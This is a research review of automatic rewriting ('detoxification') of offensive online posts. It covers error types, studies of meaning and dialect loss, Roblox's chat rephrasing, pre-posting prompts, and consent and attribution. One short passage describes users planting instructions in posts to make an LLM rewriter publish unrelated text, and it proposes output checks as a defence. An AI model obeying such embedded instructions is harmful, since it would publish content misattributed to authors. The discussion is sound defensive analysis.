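- **An unchanged copy**, to show what the scoring method gives for doing nothing.
- **Deletion of listed words**, because a rewriter that can't beat it isn't worth the cost.
- **A current LLM with a one-sentence prompt**, which takes an afternoon to set up.
- **Human rewrites**, mixed in with the other outputs so that raters grade them in the same way.

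Averages also conceal what went wrong: *GemDetox* came first in 2025 despite often writing nonsense in Amharic. A tester should count at least these errors separately:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Offence left in | "This new bus timetable is crap." |
| Milder insult | "This new bus timetable is bad, you fools." |
| Opinion reversed | "This new bus timetable is great." |
| Content lost | "This new bus timetable is bad," with no mention of the last bus |
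| Claim added | "This new bus timetable is bad and the drivers are rude." |
| Threat hidden | "Fix it or I'll smash your windows" becomes "Please fix it soon." |
| Refusal | "I can't help with that request." |
| Nonsense | "This new bus timetable is, you." |
| Needless change | "The last bus leaves too early" becomes "The final bus departs prematurely." |

A site should set a separate limit for each kind of error before it sees the results, because some errors are more serious than others. A clumsy sentence embarrasses the author slightly, but a rewrite that hides a threat could keep a moderator from seeing a real danger.

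Once people have graded a few hundred outputs, the tester can check whether an automatic score ranks the systems in the same order as the human grades. If so, the score is good enough for routine checks between human tests, provided that the scoring model was not used to label the training data or choose the outputs.

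## How rewriting changes what a post says

A rewrite can be inoffensive and fluent and still misrepresent the original author. In *Exploiting Social Media Content for Self-Supervised Style Transfer*, Ruiter, Kleinbauer and colleagues (2022) trained a rewriter without matched pairs and checked its rewrites of 100 toxic comments by hand. They judged only 39% of the rewrites adequate. 14% were still offensive, 14% reversed the author's opinion, and 27% contained invented material. The comments that led to invented material were longer, averaging 22 words, compared with 8 for those with adequate rewrites.

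Rewriters trained on pairs make fewer of these mistakes, but newer models and people still make the same kinds.

### Offence left in

Rewriting sometimes removes the swear word but keeps the insult. Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, gives the example of "You're a f\*\*\*ing waste of space", which a model turned into "You're a waste of space". Of 31 raters, 25 preferred another version, "You don't seem to be contributing much right now".

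Rewriters that stay close to the original are prone to leaving toxic content in. *Text Detoxification* describes an earlier system, YOPO, that does this while largely keeping the meaning.

A reviewer checking a rewrite for remaining offence should read it without the original, from the point of view of the person it addresses, because almost anything looks mild next to the original.

### Hateful claims in polite words

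Removing every rude word from a post can leave its prejudiced claim intact. In a survey by Mukherjee and colleagues, "He's an old geezer who doesn't understand technology" becomes "He's an older individual who may not be familiar with the technology". The rewrite drops "geezer" but still suggests a link between the man's age and his incompetence. This example is fairly harmless, but the same kind of edit to a prejudiced claim about an ethnic group would produce hate speech in polite language.

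Some posts have no rude word to remove. None of the ParaDetox workers who tried could rewrite "obviously feminists cant be good mothers or wives". A model that has to return a rewrite might write "Feminists may find family life difficult", which makes much the same claim with a hedge.

*Lost in Moderation* (2025) uses the term "implicit hate speech" for prejudice expressed through stereotypes or sarcasm, without slurs or profanity. It can do as much damage as explicit hate speech, and detectors often miss it because it lacks the usual keywords. A rewriter could therefore turn hate that a site's filter would have caught into hate that gets through. A site can prevent most of this by keeping posts that attack a group out of the rewriter, but it will miss some.

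A reviewer can reduce the rewritten post to its basic claim, in the form "this group is like that", and ask whether the site would allow anyone to make that claim, however politely.

### Opinions reversed or softened

In the best-known reversal, CondBERT changed "your types of examples are idiotic" to "very interesting". Other outputs published by Logacheva and colleagues show how easily meaning can be reversed when a swear word is part of an idiom. ParaGeDi rewrote a comment that "at least one party gives a cr\*p about humans after birth" to say that at least one party "doesn't believe in human life after birth". BART, trained on pairs, kept the meaning with "cares about humans after birth".

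A rewriter can also change who the author is criticising. In an example from Atwell and colleagues, a comment accused Republicans of inventing stories to justify their hatred of others, and one of the models rewrote it to accuse Democrats instead. A toxicity classifier isn't designed to detect this change, and a similarity score may not reveal it either, because the two versions share most of their words.

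Other reversals look like attempts to be kind. In another example from Mukherjee and colleagues, an insult followed by "it's not that difficult" becomes "it's not as simple as you thought", which contradicts the poster's factual claim. In a third, "She was hysterical and overly emotional" becomes "She expressed her emotions openly and passionately", which turns a criticism into something close to praise.

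Softening is harder to notice because the author stays on the same side. A rewrite might change "stupidly inflammatory" to "inappropriate", or add "might" and "some" to a plain accusation. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found a similar drift in essays, where extensive use of AI led to a 70% change in stance, from for or against to neutral. When LLMs edited finished essays, they also roughly doubled the amount of emotional language, both positive and negative, so emotional wording doesn't guarantee that a rewrite has kept the author's opinion. These were ordinary essays, and a rewriter meant to tone down posts is even more likely to drift towards neutral.

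To check for either kind of change, a reviewer should note who the author criticises, for what and how strongly, in the original and then in the rewrite. A quicker test is to ask whether someone on the other side of the argument could have written the new version.

### Anger and urgency lost

One original post in ParaDetox reads "my computer is broken and my phone too!! wtf is this devil sh\*t???" Workers produced three rewrites, all of which passed the checks. The first ended with "So disappointed!", the second ended by asking "what is this?", and the third only reported that both devices were broken.

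The first version expresses strong disappointment, which the original did not. The third keeps all the facts but gives no sign that its author had run out of patience, so a help desk might well answer the original faster.

Swear words often intensify the words around them, so deleting them weakens the whole sentence. In one rewrite, "I was f\*ckin bored as sh\*t" became "I was bored", although "I was bored out of my mind" would have kept the emphasis without swearing.

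This loss is common even in careful human work. For the French data in the 2025 competition, Dementieva and colleagues report how an LLM graded 600 rewrites by a linguist:

| LLM's verdict on the rewrite | Share |
|---|---|
| Same content | 10.8% |
| Slight change in tone | 61.6% |
| Reduced emotional intensity | 24.3% |
| Content not fully preserved | 3.0% |
| Content not preserved | 0.3% |

About a quarter of the rewrites were graded as weaker in emotion than the original posts, and very few as having lost content. The exact shares mean little because a single LLM assigned the grades.

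To measure how much anger or urgency is lost in rewriting, a tester can have one group of raters score the originals and another score the rewrites. The groups are separate because people who see both texts together know what the author meant and tend to read it into the milder one.

### Facts and advice added

A rewriter may add a new claim when it replaces a swear word. The model built by Laugier and colleagues changed an obvious exaggeration, "50% of teachers don't have any f\*cks to give", to "50% of teachers don't have a phd in anything", which looks like a statistic. It also changed "moron" to "republican" in a comment about a former president.

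Human writers add meaning in smaller ways. One of the sociolinguists who worked for Atwell and colleagues replaced "thinking everything is propaganda" with "thinking everything has a hidden plan", which makes the other person sound more like a conspiracy theorist. The Hebrew annotators who corrected LLM drafts had to avoid a list of faults that included imprecise synonyms and new information.

The Hebrew team also included examples of unsolicited advice in its prompt to warn the LLM against giving it, as models often do. In one of Park's examples, a model turns the accusation "You're a liar and a fraud. Everyone knows you're fake." into a request to talk. In the rewrite, the writer expresses "concerns about your actions", suggests there may have been a misunderstanding, and proposes that the two of them clarify the situation.

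*Alternative Speech* (2024) sets out guidelines for people who rewrite hate speech. One of them, "Don't try to coach," means that the writer should correct the wording without explaining what was wrong with it.

Additions are the easiest of these errors to find. A reviewer looks in the original for the source of each claim, request and piece of advice in the rewrite, and anything without a source is an addition.

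### Dialect and personal voice

Some rewrites keep the author's point but no longer sound like the author. In Atwell and colleagues' data, an expert rewrote the comment "Keep my phone gallery secrets out your f\*\*\*\*\* MOUTH" as "Don't talk about my phone gallery secrets". BART rewrote "Gosh, discrimination is such a b\*tch!" as "Discrimination is bad!", also removing "gosh", which wasn't offensive.

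Models that rewrite offensive posts also tidy up informal English, partly because many of the ParaDetox workers who wrote training data did the same while removing the offence. LLMs show a similar tendency without any such training. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports tests of six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. After the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six were more likely to continue with "I'm going to stay in my room" than "Imma stay in my room". The effect was strongest for grammatical features, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody".

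The models were continuing text rather than rewriting it, but a model that favors standard English even straight after a sentence in dialect will probably also introduce it when rewriting that sentence. Classifiers already flag harmless posts in African American English too often, so its speakers could have more of their posts rewritten and lose more of their own wording each time. The paper cites earlier research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful and wanted to choose for themselves when a model used the dialect.

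Asking the model to keep the author's voice helps only partly. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measured how three LLMs changed 13 features of style, such as the mix of function words and the variety of vocabulary, when revising personal stories. All three models moved all 13 features in the same direction. When told to preserve the author's voice, the models made smaller changes, but mostly in the same direction.

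Changing the model itself may work better. The study of African American English identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished the dialect from standard English, and strengthened that pattern while the model was running. This improved the dialect match between the text and its continuation about twice as much as the best alternative did, but a site can only do this with a model it runs itself.

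To check whether a rewrite has lost the writer's voice, a reviewer can cross out the offensive words in the original and compare the rest with the rewrite. Any difference needs a reason, such as keeping the sentence grammatical without those words. The reviewer should know the writer's dialect, because someone who doesn't may mistake "Imma" for a typo.

### Changing a few words or the whole sentence

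Park tested whether a rewriter makes fewer of these errors when it changes only the offensive words. A small model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, rewrote 60 English texts in two ways. For the local version, the prompt listed the offensive words and told the model to rewrite only those. For the whole-sentence version, it asked for a respectful rewrite that kept the meaning as far as possible.

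Half of the texts came from HateXplain, and Park wrote or selected the other half. Park also divided the 60 texts into 30 "strong" and 30 "mild" ones. All 31 raters compared both versions of every text without knowing which was which, making 1,860 judgments. For each text, a version won if more raters chose it than chose the other version or "no clear difference".

| Items | Local version won | Whole-sentence version won | Undecided |
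|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (30) | 14 | 13 | 3 |
| Mild (30) | 1 | 26 | 3 |
| All (60) | 15 | 39 | 6 |

Whole-sentence rewriting did clearly better overall, but only because of the mild items. The gap between the two groups is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001).

Raters chose the local version 600 times and the whole-sentence version 981 times, and saw no clear difference in the other 279 judgments. They gave one main reason for each choice.

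| Main reason | Chose local | Chose whole-sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids unnecessary changes | 41.7% | 8.1% |
| Keeps the meaning better | 26.8% | 8.6% |
| Removes the offence more effectively | 11.3% | 29.0% |
| The other version leaves too much offence | 3.0% | 36.0% |
| Better balance of the two aims | 10.3% | 12.0% |
| Reads better | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| No clear difference | 0.0% | 0.8% |

About two thirds of the choices for local editing were based on preserving meaning or avoiding needless changes, while about two thirds of those for whole-sentence rewriting were based on offence. The "liar and a fraud" text illustrates the case for local editing. The local version, "You're not being entirely honest, and some might have concerns about your authenticity", is weak but still an accusation. It received 23 votes, against 8 for the version that proposed clarifying the situation.

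Local editing does not always keep the meaning, however. For one mild item, "That was a dumb comment—think before you speak", the local version changed "dumb" to "thoughtful". The whole-sentence version, "Next time, consider your words more carefully", won by 26 votes to 4, mostly because it kept the meaning or read better. Park reports voters' reasons for all 60 items together, so it is unclear why local editing did so badly on the mild ones in general.

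GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini judged the same pairs. They chose the whole-sentence version for 42 and 46 of the 60 items respectively, so they agreed with the human raters about the overall winner, but they favoured it about equally in both groups. Where both the model and the raters had a clear preference, GPT-4o agreed with the raters 67% of the time and GPT-4o mini 69%. Always picking the whole-sentence version would have done no worse, matching the raters on 39 of the 54 items where they had a clear preference (72%). Newer models might do better.

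An automatic score was even less help, because the weights given to similarity and toxicity can largely determine which version wins. On the 30 HateXplain texts, the local version won 26 times when the score counted only similarity to the original, and 7 times when it counted only the reduction in toxicity.

Park rightly avoids recommending that a method be chosen by severity. Nobody independently checked the division into strong and mild items. The HateXplain texts counted as strong if annotators had labelled them hate speech and mild if annotators had labelled them offensive. The two prompts also differed in more than one way, since only the local one listed the offensive words and restricted the edit. On a live site, a program would have to find those words and would sometimes make mistakes.

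Each item had enough raters to make its result fairly reliable, but there were only 60 items, with one output per method from one small model. A larger model would be less likely to call a dumb comment thoughtful. Still, the result shows that a site should test both methods on its own posts, and that "change as little as possible" is not a safe default.

### Is tone part of the message?

All of this assumes that a reviewer can separate what a post says from how it says it. If the insult or the anger is part of what the author means, no inoffensive rewrite can keep the whole meaning.

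Data from the field support this objection. In a dataset by Dementieva and colleagues, the notes on "You made a mistake you a\*\*" describe its tone as aggressive and its implied sentiment as hostile. The rewrite, "You made a mistake", keeps the criticism, but readers would not learn that the author was hostile. On the scale for the French rewrites, a change of tone also counts as a small loss of content, and only about one in nine rewrites kept the content unchanged.

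Tone also carries information that readers use. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, asked four LLMs to polish messages before sending while keeping their meaning. One, Llama 3.1 8B, changed "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". Chen and Chen then used a program to estimate how toxic, polite or emotional each message was, and compared its estimates with people's ratings of the originals.

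After Llama polished the messages, the program's toxicity estimates kept only 42% of their original correlation with the human ratings, and its politeness estimates kept 67%. Translating the messages into German and back preserved at least 89% of every such correlation, so rewording alone does not explain the loss. Retraining the program on polished text recovered only 39% of the lost correlation for toxicity, because polishing had made mild and hostile messages nearly identical. In a simulation where half the writers used the polisher, a search for the most hostile tenth found 73% of those who wrote unaided and 6% of those who used it.

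This is indirect evidence about rewriting, because the polishers were not told to remove offence and the readers were programs. But a rewriter that works as intended would hide hostility at least as well. That would suit someone who only wants to read about buses, but it would be a serious loss to a moderator looking for a harasser, or to the person being harassed.

Defenders of rewriting reply that they never claimed to preserve everything in a post. Logacheva and colleagues want to "keep the useful content intact", and Atwell and colleagues observe that many comments removed by Reddit's moderators contributed something besides offence to the discussion. *Alternative Speech* sets out its priorities most explicitly. Under its guidelines, writers should preserve the speaker's intent as far as possible and are advised to keep a similar tone, but they must remove the harm even when the meaning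 cannot be kept.

This is a good reason to rewrite posts instead of deleting them, since deletion removes the content along with the tone. But it gives little support to the claim that a rewrite "preserves the meaning", and researchers should say which parts of the meaning they intend to keep. What counts as "useful" also depends on who is using it. The bus company may want only the complaint about the last bus, while the author may mainly want the planners to know how angry people are.

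Anger and insult can often be separated, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. In Chen and Chen's experiment, estimates of emotional intensity kept 93% of their correlation with human ratings after the same polishing that removed most of the toxicity signal. The two results come from different sets of messages, so they aren't strictly comparable, but human rewrites also suggest that anger can remain when the insult is removed. The Italian annotators who turned an obscene send-off into "get out of my face" removed the obscenity but kept the author's anger clear.

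## Putting a rewriter into a live service

How much harm a bad rewrite does depends on where the rewriter runs, because that determines who can catch the mistake.

| | On the author's draft | In transit | On the reader's screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the wording | The author | The service | The program, for a reader who has turned it on |
| Who sees the original | The author, and perhaps the company | The author and the company | Everyone else, and ideally the reader on request |
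| Time available | A few seconds | About a second in a live chat | Anything from an instant to hours |
| If the rewrite is wrong | The author can reject it | Everyone reads it as the author's words | One reader is misled, but the original still exists |

A rewriter that changes messages between sending and delivery has the least room for error and the least time. According to Michigan Public (2024), as many as 50,000 messages could be passing through Roblox's systems at any moment. That volume rules out slow methods such as Wang's AMEND, which calls a model several times for each post.

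### Roblox's chat rephrasing

In March 2026, Roblox, which is popular with children, began rewording profanity in chat messages before delivering them. For example, "Hurry tf up!" might become "Hurry up!" Its filter previously replaced any rule-breaking text with hash signs.

When the program rewords a message on Roblox, it notifies everyone in the chat. Swearing still breaks the rules, and players who keep doing it face the same penalties as before. The feature works only in chat inside games, which Roblox limits to players who have passed an age check and are in similar age groups or have linked their accounts as "Trusted Connections".

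Roblox offers rephrasing in every language its automatic translation tools support, but its moderation may not work equally well in all of them. *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* (Al Shouk, 2026) reported in November that the company had disabled chat entirely in the United Arab Emirates.

Roblox gives few details of how the rewording works and no error rate. It says more about the filter that decides which messages break the rules. Small specialised models check the messages and pass only the doubtful ones to very large models, which reason better but are too slow to check everything in real time.

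Roblox's own announcement attributes a 5% fall in filtered messages and a 6% fall in penalties resulting from abuse reports to experiments in 2025 with notifications and time-outs, before rephrasing launched. Digital Watch's *New AI feature keeps Roblox chat respectful and flowing* also attributes the results to earlier warnings, but some news reports credit rephrasing. BriefGlance's *Roblox Deploys AI Chat Rephrasing Amidst Content Moderation Challenges* attributes them to rephrasing and better filters, and misreports the 6% as a fall in abuse reports.

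These figures are hard to interpret even as evidence for warnings, because Roblox tested notifications together with time-outs, which prevent swearing by temporarily barring players from chat.

As of early December 2026, Roblox did not appear to have published any results for the rephrasing feature itself. The company says it wants to get rid of the hash signs, but counting them would be a poor test, because rewording a swear word removes them whether or not players swear less. Players might even swear more, because the old filter could block a whole message over a swear word, whereas now most of the message gets through.

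Critics have worried more about imitators than about Roblox. In Techdirt's *Roblox Rolls Out AI-Powered Real-Time Rephrasing Of Profanity Within Chat*, Glyn Moody accepts that parents may welcome the feature but calls it "a dangerous proof of concept". Moody imagines a government using the same technique to push posts towards conformity, with the new wording visible to everyone except the author. Roblox's notices prevent this secrecy, but another service could leave them out. The technique may also spread to speech. TechSpot's *Microsoft patent filing describes AI that rewrites what people say in livestreams* (2026) reports on a plan to do this in real time, although a patent filing doesn't mean Microsoft will build it.

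### Warnings, pauses and suggested wording

A prompt shown before an author posts a draft can interrupt them, warn that the post may offend, and suggest a different wording. Most experiments combine at least two of these, so it is hard to tell which one changes behaviour.

Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, tested a prompt that warned users before they posted but suggested no new wording. All three worked or had worked at Twitter, where the trial ran for six weeks. It included 219,052 users who had written at least one English reply that Twitter's classifier scored as offensive. When half of these users tried to send such a reply, the prompt showed them the text again and asked whether they wanted to review it. They could send, edit or delete it. The other half saw no prompt.

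The prompted users sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies, an average of 5.8 each instead of 6.2, and their total number of replies did not change significantly. Most prompts had no immediate effect:

| What the author did | Per 100 prompts |
|---|---|
| Sent the reply unchanged | 69 |
| Cancelled it | 9 |
| Edited it to be less offensive | 8 |
| Edited it but left it equally offensive | 13 |
| Edited it to be more offensive | 1 |

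The last three rows are estimates based on 100 edited replies that the researchers labelled by hand. Outside raters judged a larger sample and found 34% of the edited replies inoffensive, or about 7 per 100 prompts.

Prompted users were also 12.9% less likely to go on to write five or more replies that qualified for a prompt. Other people's answers to prompted replies were slightly less likely to be offensive (2.9% against 3.1%). But users grew used to the prompts, cancelling 11% of replies at the first one and a smaller share at each later one.

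Every prompted user got both the interruption and the warning, so the trial can't separate their effects. A neutral screen that read "Send now?" might have produced some of the same reduction.

In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested suggested wording without a warning. In October 2022, they paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun laws for online chats. In half of the conditions they compared, one partner got help from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. At every other turn, it offered three rewordings of the message that person was about to send. One restated the other partner's point, one acknowledged the other partner's view as legitimate, and one was simply more polite. The sender could pick one, edit it or send the original.

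People whose partners had this help rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in chats without it. They also scored 2.5 points higher on a measure of respect for opponents' right to their views, and about 6 points higher if the chat lasted long enough for all four prompts. The people who got the suggestions became more respectful of opponents too, but did not rate the conversation higher. Nearly three months later, Argyle and colleagues found no sign that any of these effects had lasted.

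The suggestions appeared whatever the tone of the message, so this was not a test of rewriting offensive posts. Many of them also did more than remove rudeness. For example, "I can see you care a lot about this issue" adds a sentiment that the author may not have had. That would count as an error in a detoxification test, but here it may be why the partner felt understood.

Participants accepted 1,798 of 2,742 suggestions, about two thirds. But elsewhere Argyle and colleagues report 899 replaced messages, exactly half as many, so the true rate may be lower.

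A high acceptance rate would not prove that authors liked the wording. In interviews for *Reactive Writers* (2026), most participants recalled accepting AI suggestions because they broadly agreed with them, and some accepted anything that did not contradict their plans. Accepting may have been the easiest option. In *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (2024), people who edited an LLM's suggestions made them much less positive and slightly more toxic. Some complained of "HR-sounding language". A suggestion that keeps the author's annoyance may therefore be more useful than a very polite one.

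### Draft tools in 2026

Newer tools detect toxic wording, explain it and suggest changes. *DeMod* (2024) used ChatGPT for all three. *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue* (Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield, October 2026) described a similar system for programmers' forums such as Stack Overflow. The system marks the offensive words, tells the user what kind of offence they cause and, for highly offensive comments, offers rewordings. The user can choose one or write a new version.

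For "Why the f\*\*\*ing phantom downvote?", a complaint about an anonymous negative vote, the rewriter might suggest replacing the swear word with "pointless", "useless" or "same". The first two keep the annoyance, which Cheriyan and colleagues tried to preserve. "Same" implies an earlier downvote, so an author in a hurry could post a claim they didn't intend.

Thirty students and computing professionals tried the system. On average, 87% agreed that it was easy to use and 98% that it was helpful. But they typed offensive comments at the researchers' request and were not about to post them in anger. The study therefore does not support the paper's claim that the system effectively reduces offensive language.

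The system took an average of 4.6 seconds to reword a comment, and some participants wanted it to be faster. Its classifier for the rudest comments was trained on Stack Overflow and caught only 14% of such comments on GitHub, 30% on Slack and 38% on Gitter. The system also uses Perspective API to confirm that a comment is offensive, so it will need a substitute for that service when it closes.

Apps for separated parents already offer this kind of help. According to TalkingParents' *Co-parenting support tools*, a scanner rates a draft as positive, neutral or negative and flags language that may seem hostile, and a separate tool helps with the wording. Only the author sees the rating. In AppClose's *Co-Parent Assist™*, only the sent message becomes part of the record, but the company may keep the draft and the suggestion.

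### Rewriting for the reader

In August 2026, the journalist Gina Chua built a tool called The Politer in about an hour by chatting with Anthropic's Claude. A reader gives it a social network thread, and it discards the insults, looks for the arguments on each side, builds the best version of each and writes a neutral report (Chua, 2026, *Politeness Man*). It turned a 500-comment thread about transgender athletes into about 500 words.

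The tool produces a summary of the thread rather than a set of rewrites. It doesn't show who wrote what, and its "best version" of an argument may be better than anything in the thread. That suited Chua, who wanted to understand the other side's case without reading the abuse. It would be less useful to the bus company, because a list of the best arguments wouldn't show whether five passengers or 500 had missed the last bus. Chua did almost no debugging and does not present the tool as a real product.

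BestInterest, another app for separated parents, rewrites individual messages. Its maker says on Product Hunt that it automatically "neutralizes" emotionally charged messages from the other parent. Mistakes could be serious, because a parent who reads only the calm version might miss a threat or a change to a child's pickup time.

*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether softened wording protects people who have to read abuse. Eighty people acted as moderators for a fictional news site and judged 100 comments. One group saw the original comments, a second saw them with the targeted group's name covered, and a third saw paraphrases of the offensive expressions. The fourth had both kinds of protection and could click to reveal the original words.

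People who saw altered comments rated the hate as less severe, but they finished no less tired and in no better mood than those who read the originals. Accuracy was similar, at 75% to 80% in every group, and the two groups that saw paraphrases caught slightly more of the hateful comments. In interviews, participants still described the system as a buffer that gave them time to prepare for the worst comments. One short session may be too little to reveal a benefit that builds up over months of moderating. Because altered comments received lower severity ratings, moderators on any site that bases penalties on severity would need to see the original before choosing a penalty.

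### Does seeing less abuse change behaviour?

The largest trials on this question tested filtering, which hides offensive posts, rather than rewriting. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two of them, each with 100,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours.

The first, in 2022, hid comments that a member had reported and a model considered likely to break the rules. It reduced views of offensive comments by only 12%, probably because many people saw the comments before anyone reported them. The second began in November 2023 and used Perspective API to score each post and comment as soon as it appeared. If the toxicity score was 0.7 or more, it hid the post or comment from the newsfeed. This cut views of offensive posts by 95%.

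Users did not visit the site more or less often, read more, post more or write fewer offensive posts in either trial. The only other significant change was a small fall in the average toxicity of the comments people viewed in the second trial. The trials did not measure how users felt, so people may have enjoyed the site more without using it differently.

Grüning and Katsaros attribute the lack of change to hiding posts without telling anyone. They point to an earlier Facebook study in which authors wrote fewer offensive comments after the site removed one of their comments and notified them, but not after it silently hid one. This is plausible for authors, but there is a simpler explanation for readers. Even a nearly perfect filter barely changed what most people saw, because only about one in 1,700 posts viewed by the second trial's unfiltered group counted as offensive.

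*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment on a platform in India in which replacing personalised recommendations with random posts reduced the number of toxic posts people viewed by 27% and the number they shared by 20%. People also viewed 14% fewer posts of all kinds. Because random selection changed far more than the amount of abuse, the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if a site kept the same posts and changed only their wording.

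Like silent filtering, a rewriter on the reader's screen gives the author no feedback. It may make reading more pleasant, but there is little reason to expect it to make anyone write more politely.

### How authors respond to a challenge

Telling people that their posts are offensive does not reliably change their behaviour either. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with moderators of seven Reddit communities to contact users whose removed comments Perspective had scored as toxic, and invited them to talk to a chatbot about their behaviour online. About 12% agreed. Some of these 893 participants were placed in a comparison group that did not get a conversation.

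The first set of chatbots asked users about the removed comment, for example "Why do you think you wrote that?" Of those conversations, 29% included hostility and 12% included some self-reflection. A second set asked more general questions about online behaviour in a more casual tone, which reduced hostility to 11% and raised self-reflection to 34%.

Some participants apologised or asked for advice. Others argued that the target had deserved it, that the chatbot did not know the context, or that the chatbot was condescending. One objected that once everyone spoke inoffensively, "you will be happily controlling our thoughts via controlling our speech".

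Over the following month, participants who had talked to a chatbot showed no significant fall in toxic behaviour compared with those who had not. Foote and colleagues suggest the conversations may have gone best with people who were already unlikely to be toxic.

These results weaken the case that a rewriter will teach people to be civil, although a chatbot conversation after a comment is removed is very different from a suggestion before posting. They also give a service a reason to word its notices carefully. "Here is a version that follows the rules" is less accusing than asking people why they were rude. Because 88% of the people contacted never took part, the study can't show how the average person whose comment was removed would react to a rewriter they hadn't chosen.

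### Getting round the rewriter

Some users will try to keep the offence and avoid the intervention. In 18% of the edited replies that Katsaros and colleagues labelled, the only change was a disguised swear word, for instance with asterisks. Another 23% had no substantial change. A suggested rewrite probably wouldn't help someone who disguises a swear word, because they aren't struggling to find a better one.

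Rewriting messages in transit makes some kinds of evasion easier, because players who can see which messages the program changes can try different spellings until one gets through. Roblox says its updated filter is better at catching letters replaced with numbers or symbols, but gives no figure for this. Its reported twentyfold reduction in missed cases applies to personal information, such as phone numbers, not to swearing.

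Users can also switch to insults without swear words. Roblox's rephrasing started with profanity, so a sarcastic "Great job, genius" might not trigger it. Someone who wants to insult a whole group could also keep asking a draft tool for suggestions until it produced a polite version that the site's classifier accepted.

Users may also try to manipulate an LLM-based rewriter by putting instructions to the model in a post, as some of the Reddit users did with the chatbots. If this worked, a user could make the service publish text unrelated to the original post. A service should therefore check the output for offence as well as the input, compare the two for meaning, and block the message if the output fails either check.

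### The missing trials

None of the studies of prompts on drafts shows what a suggested rewrite adds to a warning:

| Study | Interruption | Warning | Suggested wording | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katsaros and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Offensive replies sent |
| Argyle and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Opinions of the chat and of opponents |
| Cheriyan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Opinions of the tool |

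To separate the effects of a pause, a warning and a suggested rewrite, a site could randomly assign users whose drafts are flagged to four groups. One would see nothing, one a neutral pause, one a pause with a warning, and one a pause with a warning and a suggested rewrite. If offensive replies varied as much between users as they did on Twitter, the trial would need more than 300,000 users per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a further 2% reduction from the suggested rewrite. Detecting a further 6% reduction would take fewer than 40,000 users per group.

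There are no published figures on how often Roblox's program for rewriting messages in transit changes a player's meaning, whether teammates misunderstand the new wording, or whether players swear more once their messages get through. Roblox could easily estimate how often the meaning changes by showing a random sample of senders their original message and the rewrite, and asking whether the two mean the same thing.

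Reader-side rewriting is easier for outsiders to test because it doesn't need the platform's help. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a browser extension to change which posts people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit, and in what order. 9,386 people kept it installed for at least a week. *Social-Annotate* (2026) describes an extension that can replace the text of posts with a model's rewrites, with or without telling the reader. Researchers could use it to test whether people who read softened posts stay longer in an argument, reply more politely or misjudge how angry the other side is.

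## Consent, attribution and the right to object

Deleting a post silences its author, but a site that rewrites the post can publish words under the author's name that the author never wrote.

### A rewrite that reverses the author's view

Suppose a hospital porter who finishes work at midnight writes on the town's message board, "Only an idiot would scrap the night bus." A program that rewrites messages before publishing them removes the insult, fixes the grammar and posts "I would scrap the night bus." The porter's colleagues, who need that bus, are furious. The bus company, which is collecting residents' views, counts the porter as in favour of scrapping it.

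When a program rewrites a sentence in a porter's post, the porter is its speaker only in name. Most of the words are still the porter's, but nobody holds the opinion they now express. The company that runs the message board is the obvious party to hold responsible, since it chose the program and published the result, even though no one there wrote or read the sentence.

Only someone who can compare the original post with the rewrite can correct the mistake. Readers can't do this, and the porter who wrote the post can do it only if the site shows authors what everyone else sees. A moderator needs a stored copy of the original. If the site restores the porter's words an hour later, it should also tell the people who replied, because those who read the wrong version may never come back.

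Rewriting also lets users deny what they did write. Once people know that a site rewrites posts, a councillor who called for scrapping the night bus can claim the software wrote that, and nobody can disprove this without the original post.

In the libel case Masson v. New Yorker Magazine (1991), the US Supreme Court held that deliberately changing a public figure's words is not a knowing falsehood unless the change materially alters the meaning. The night-bus rewrite would fail that test, though deleting a "damn" would pass. Because a program has no intentions, a court would probably ask what the company knew about the program's errors.

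### Hidden and coerced editing

A post's author may not know about a rewrite, let alone agree to it. Techdirt raised the prospect of governments secretly rewriting posts and compared it to Chinese chatbots that censor their own answers without notifying users. Secret rewriting would be worse, because the altered text would appear under the user's name.

Roblox tells everyone in a chat when it has rephrased a message, so the rewriting is not secret, but telling users about a rewrite is not the same as getting their consent. Its announcement mentions no way to refuse a rewrite, although Roblox promises "additional controls for users" at some point. The company also admits that "we won't always rephrase things perfectly".

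A service could let users opt out of rewriting, so that it blocks their rule-breaking messages instead of rewording them. Some users may prefer being blocked to being misquoted. Suggesting a rewrite before publication is better, because nothing appears until the author accepts it. But acceptance means little if the only alternative is not to post at all, so authors should also be able to submit their own revision, moderated under the same rules.

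Consent through the terms of service is the weakest kind, because few people read the terms, and those who do can't tell from a general permission to edit what a particular rewrite will look like.

### Tone policing

Tone policing means objecting to how someone makes a complaint instead of dealing with the complaint. Suppose a tenant writes, "You've ignored this damn mould for two years and my kid can't breathe", and a rewriting system turns it into "I would appreciate some attention to the mould." The landlord replies that the tenant should open a window, and the system leaves that unchanged because it is polite. People protesting mistreatment have more reason to be angry than the people they accuse, so a rule about rudeness can alter only one side of an argument. Classifiers that mistake a dialect for abuse make this worse for the groups who speak it.

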